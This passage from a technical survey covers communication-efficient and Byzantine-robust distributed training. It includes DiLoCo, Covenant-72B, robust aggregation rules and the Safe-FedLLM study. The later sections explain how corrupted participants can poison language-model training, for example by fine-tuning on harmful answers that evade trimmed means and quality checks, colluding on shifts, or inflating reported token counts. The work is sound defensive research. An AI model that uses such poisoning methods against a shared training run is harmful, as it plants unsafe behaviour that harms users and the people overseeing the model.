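The figures in the first row look too high. DiLoCo appears to save a factor of about 2,100, but averaging every 128 steps should by itself save only a factor of 128. The comparison between the two DiLoCo intervals is more reliable.

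*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) attributes the loss of quality to the copies moving apart between averages, which makes their average update less useful. Using more copies also lowers quality. According to *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026), Horoi and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing the plain average with a rule that evens out the strength of the update across directions.

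In 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on eight groups of chips and matched ordinary training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. It also simulated hardware failures in a system of 1.2 million chips. Under those conditions, a model with 5 billion parameters scored 69.8 on text benchmarks and the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 69.7 and 58% for ordinary training.

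Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round of 30 local steps. They used SparseLoCo, a compression method from *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). Each participant sends only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times fewer. Each participant adds what it left out to its later updates. A round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication.

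The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% and 84.3%. The comparison shows that the method works at this scale, but not how much it lowers quality, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and had different training data.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) directly compares training on volunteer machines with training in a data centre, using a smaller model with 8.6 billion parameters. Volunteers provided 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. Each machine held only one of seven parts of the model, and machines with the same part occasionally averaged a small fraction of their parameters. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days, yet the loss stayed close to that of the reference run in a data centre. With the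 same computing power, the system did 63% as much training as a data centre would. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes a related system for models with more than 100 billion parameters.

### When only one round is possible

All these runs average many times. If the machines can communicate only once and started from different initial weights, the server can try to reorder the networks' hidden units to match before averaging. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, did this for pairs of image classifiers and could then average them with almost no increase in loss, but only if the networks were very wide.

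A simpler option is to average the networks' predictions instead of their parameters. In the example above, A and B both predict |x|, and so does the average of their predictions. For classification, the log-loss of the average prediction is never higher than the mean of the networks' log-losses. If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to the correct class, their losses are 0.11 and 0.92, with a mean of 0.51. The average probability is 0.65, which has a loss of 0.43.

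Averaging predictions also limits the effect of corruption without any special rule. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so one corrupted network out of m can change an average probability by at most 1/m.

The main drawback is that the server must store and run all m networks. *One-Shot Federated Learning* (Guha, Talwalkar and Smith, 2019) addresses the same problem for support vector machines by training a single model to imitate the combined predictions. This technique, called distillation, also works for networks, but the server needs suitable inputs, which can be unlabeled. Another problem arises when the machines hold different kinds of data. If each of ten machines has seen only one digit, a different one for each machine, and always predicts it, the average prediction gives every digit a probability of 10%.

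One-round methods are a reasonable choice for moderately sized classifiers, or when all machines briefly fine-tune the same pretrained model and so start in the same low-loss region. Repeated averaging is still the established approach for pretraining a language model from scratch.

### How corrupted machines exploit local training

A corrupted machine can do more harm with one message if it sends the result of many local steps instead of a single gradient. Suppose ten machines take steps of size 0.01, and bad data on one of them shift its gradient by 1 in the same direction at every step. Sending one gradient puts the averaged step off by 0.001, while sending the result of 100 local steps puts the average off by up to 0.1. A hundred rounds of single gradients could add up to the same error, but after each round the honest machines would compute new gradients at the shared point, which could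 counteract the error. A limit on the norm of each message also has to be looser with local training, because honest updates are larger.

When the loss has many minima, the harm from a corrupted machine can persist after every machine is honest, whereas with a single minimum further honest training would undo it. Suppose nine honest machines in the two-unit example send the correct weights (1, −1), and the tenth sends (−11, −1). The average is (−0.2, −1). Neither unit now responds to positive inputs, so those inputs contribute nothing to the gradient. Further training leads to (−0.1, −0.9), where the network is right for every negative input but predicts 0 for every positive one, even if all ten machines are honest from then on.

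A median or trimmed mean would have excluded the −11, but corrupted machines can still shift either one slightly by sending values close to the honest ones. If 10% of the machines are corrupted, they can move the median by 0.14 standard errors of a single machine's update each round. Where the loss is nearly flat, the gradient is too small to correct these shifts, so they accumulate. After 100 rounds they add up to 14 standard errors, whereas chance alone would typically produce a total shift of about 1.3 with 100 machines.

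*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) describes this kind of attack and a remedy. Each machine sends a running average of its recent gradients, which is less noisy than a single gradient, so a corrupted machine can hide only a smaller shift. Averaging 100 independent gradients makes the largest shift it can hide ten times smaller. The remedy doesn't help against shifts that resemble real differences between the machines' data.

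### Robust averaging after many local steps

Local steps also average out noise, so they can make a robust rule more effective. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, proved this for federated averaging with a robust rule in place of the mean. With the trimmed mean, the average squared gradient over the rounds falls to a floor of order

α × (σ²/H + ζ²),

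where σ² is the variance of the noise in one gradient, ζ² measures the differences between honest machines, and α is the corrupted share that the server allows for. With α = 0.2, σ² = 1 and ζ² = 0.01, the floor drops from 0.20 with one local step to 0.008 with 35, leaving out constants. If ζ² is 1, it only drops from 0.40 to 0.21.

The theorem requires the step size to shrink in proportion to 1/H, so each machine's parameters move no further in a round with many steps than in a round with one. It doesn't cover DiLoCo, which saves communication by letting the parameters move far in each round and also uses other optimisers. For another robust method with local steps, *Bant* (2025) reports that convergence gets worse in proportion to the length of the round.

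Allouah and colleagues trained small image classifiers on 150 machines, using 5 to 35 local steps. They corrupted 30 machines in one test and 15 in the other. More local steps improved accuracy against the stronger attacks, as the theory predicts. They also warn against using too few machines in each round, because corrupted machines may by chance form a majority of those chosen. With 15 of the 150 machines corrupted, their formula gives a minimum of 26 machines per round to be 99% sure of avoiding this over 500 rounds.

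Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) tested longer local training in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*. They trained ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters, on 16 machines. Each machine took 98 local steps per round when the machines had similar data, and 49 when their data was very unequal. In half of the tests, four of the machines sent random noise. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly among ten classes, where guessing would score 10%.

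| Values trimmed from each end | Similar data, none corrupted | Similar data, 4 corrupted | Unequal data, none corrupted | Unequal data, 4 corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (plain mean) | 80.2 | 10.0 | 65.6 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 25.7 | 51.9 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 75.8 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 43.4 | 43.7 |

When the machines held similar data, trimming the right number recovered almost all the lost accuracy. Trimming one too few severely reduced accuracy, while trimming three too many lowered it by about two points. When the machines' data differed, trimming substantially reduced accuracy even if no machine was corrupted. However, random noise is an easy attack to resist because it is conspicuous and pushes in no consistent direction.

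Chen and colleagues also proved that a rule designed to tolerate k corrupted machines, when f of the m machines really are corrupted, has a worst-case floor of at least

k/(m − f − k) × ζ²,

and that a suitable rule reaches this order. With 16 machines and four corrupted, the factor is 0.5 for k = 4 and 1.4 for k = 7.

For losses with many minima, these theorems guarantee only a small gradient, and a network with a small gradient can still be poor. The damaged two-unit network above, for example, has a gradient of exactly zero. Researchers have so far only measured how accurate the networks are, not proved guarantees for it.

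The floor can disappear if the honest machines can identify the corrupted ones. Zhang and colleagues proved this in 2026 for their method, which works on networks of machines without a server. Once the method has removed the corrupted machines, the gradient tends to zero as fast as if there had been none. The proof covers single gradient steps but not long local training.

### Language models with untrusted machines

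The largest controlled tests of robust rules with local training involve fine-tuning. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The machines trained only LoRA matrices, which are small additions to the model's fixed weights. Honest machines trained on ordinary conversations, and malicious ones on harmful answers. The safety score below is the percentage of responses to harmful requests that passed an automatic check.

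| Malicious machines | Rule | Safety score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | Mean | 90.8 |
| 30% | Mean | 51.7 |
| 30% | Trimmed mean | 51.5 |
| 30% | Best of the other existing rules tested | 61.7 |
| 30% | Safe-FedLLM, best version | 91.9 |

The trimmed mean gave no protection. The malicious updates came from normal training on harmful text, so their individual coordinates probably looked ordinary. A simple classifier could recognise them from the combined pattern in the model's first layer. But Tao and colleagues had trained the classifier on labelled examples of honest and malicious updates, and a new kind of attack might look different.

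A general test of quality would have missed the attack. With plain averaging, the model scored 2.72 for ordinary conversation without malicious machines and 3.18 with them. A server that runs only such a test could accept a model that has become much less safe.

In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) look for inconsistent updates by comparing groups of machines instead of pairs. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 to classify news articles and questions, and report 1.2% higher accuracy than with existing defences.

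No published pretraining experiment seems to have tested a median, trimmed mean or similar rule with billions of parameters and a known share of corrupted machines. The closest case is Covenant-72B, a model whose training anyone with enough hardware could join. It relied on Gauntlet, a scoring system that *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduced with a model of 1.2 billion parameters. A validator applies a participant's update to the model and measures how much the loss falls on a small sample of text. To discourage copying, the participant gets a negative score if the update lowers the loss more on random text than on the text assigned to that participant. The system then rescales the best updates by their median length, so that none dominates because of its size, and averages them.

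These precautions evidently worked well enough to produce a useful model, but nobody knows how many participants, if any, were hostile. If four of 20 selected participants colluded, they could still move the average by a fifth of the median length in each round. An update that lowers the loss on ordinary text but also adds harmful behaviour might pass the test.

Of the other two large runs, Agora verifies the software of every machine that joins, while Decoupled DiLoCo is designed to handle groups of chips that crash or fall behind, not hostile ones. Decoupled DiLoCo weights each group by the square of its reported number of tokens divided by its number of steps. If one of eight equal groups reported ten times its actual number of tokens, it would get 93% of the total weight.
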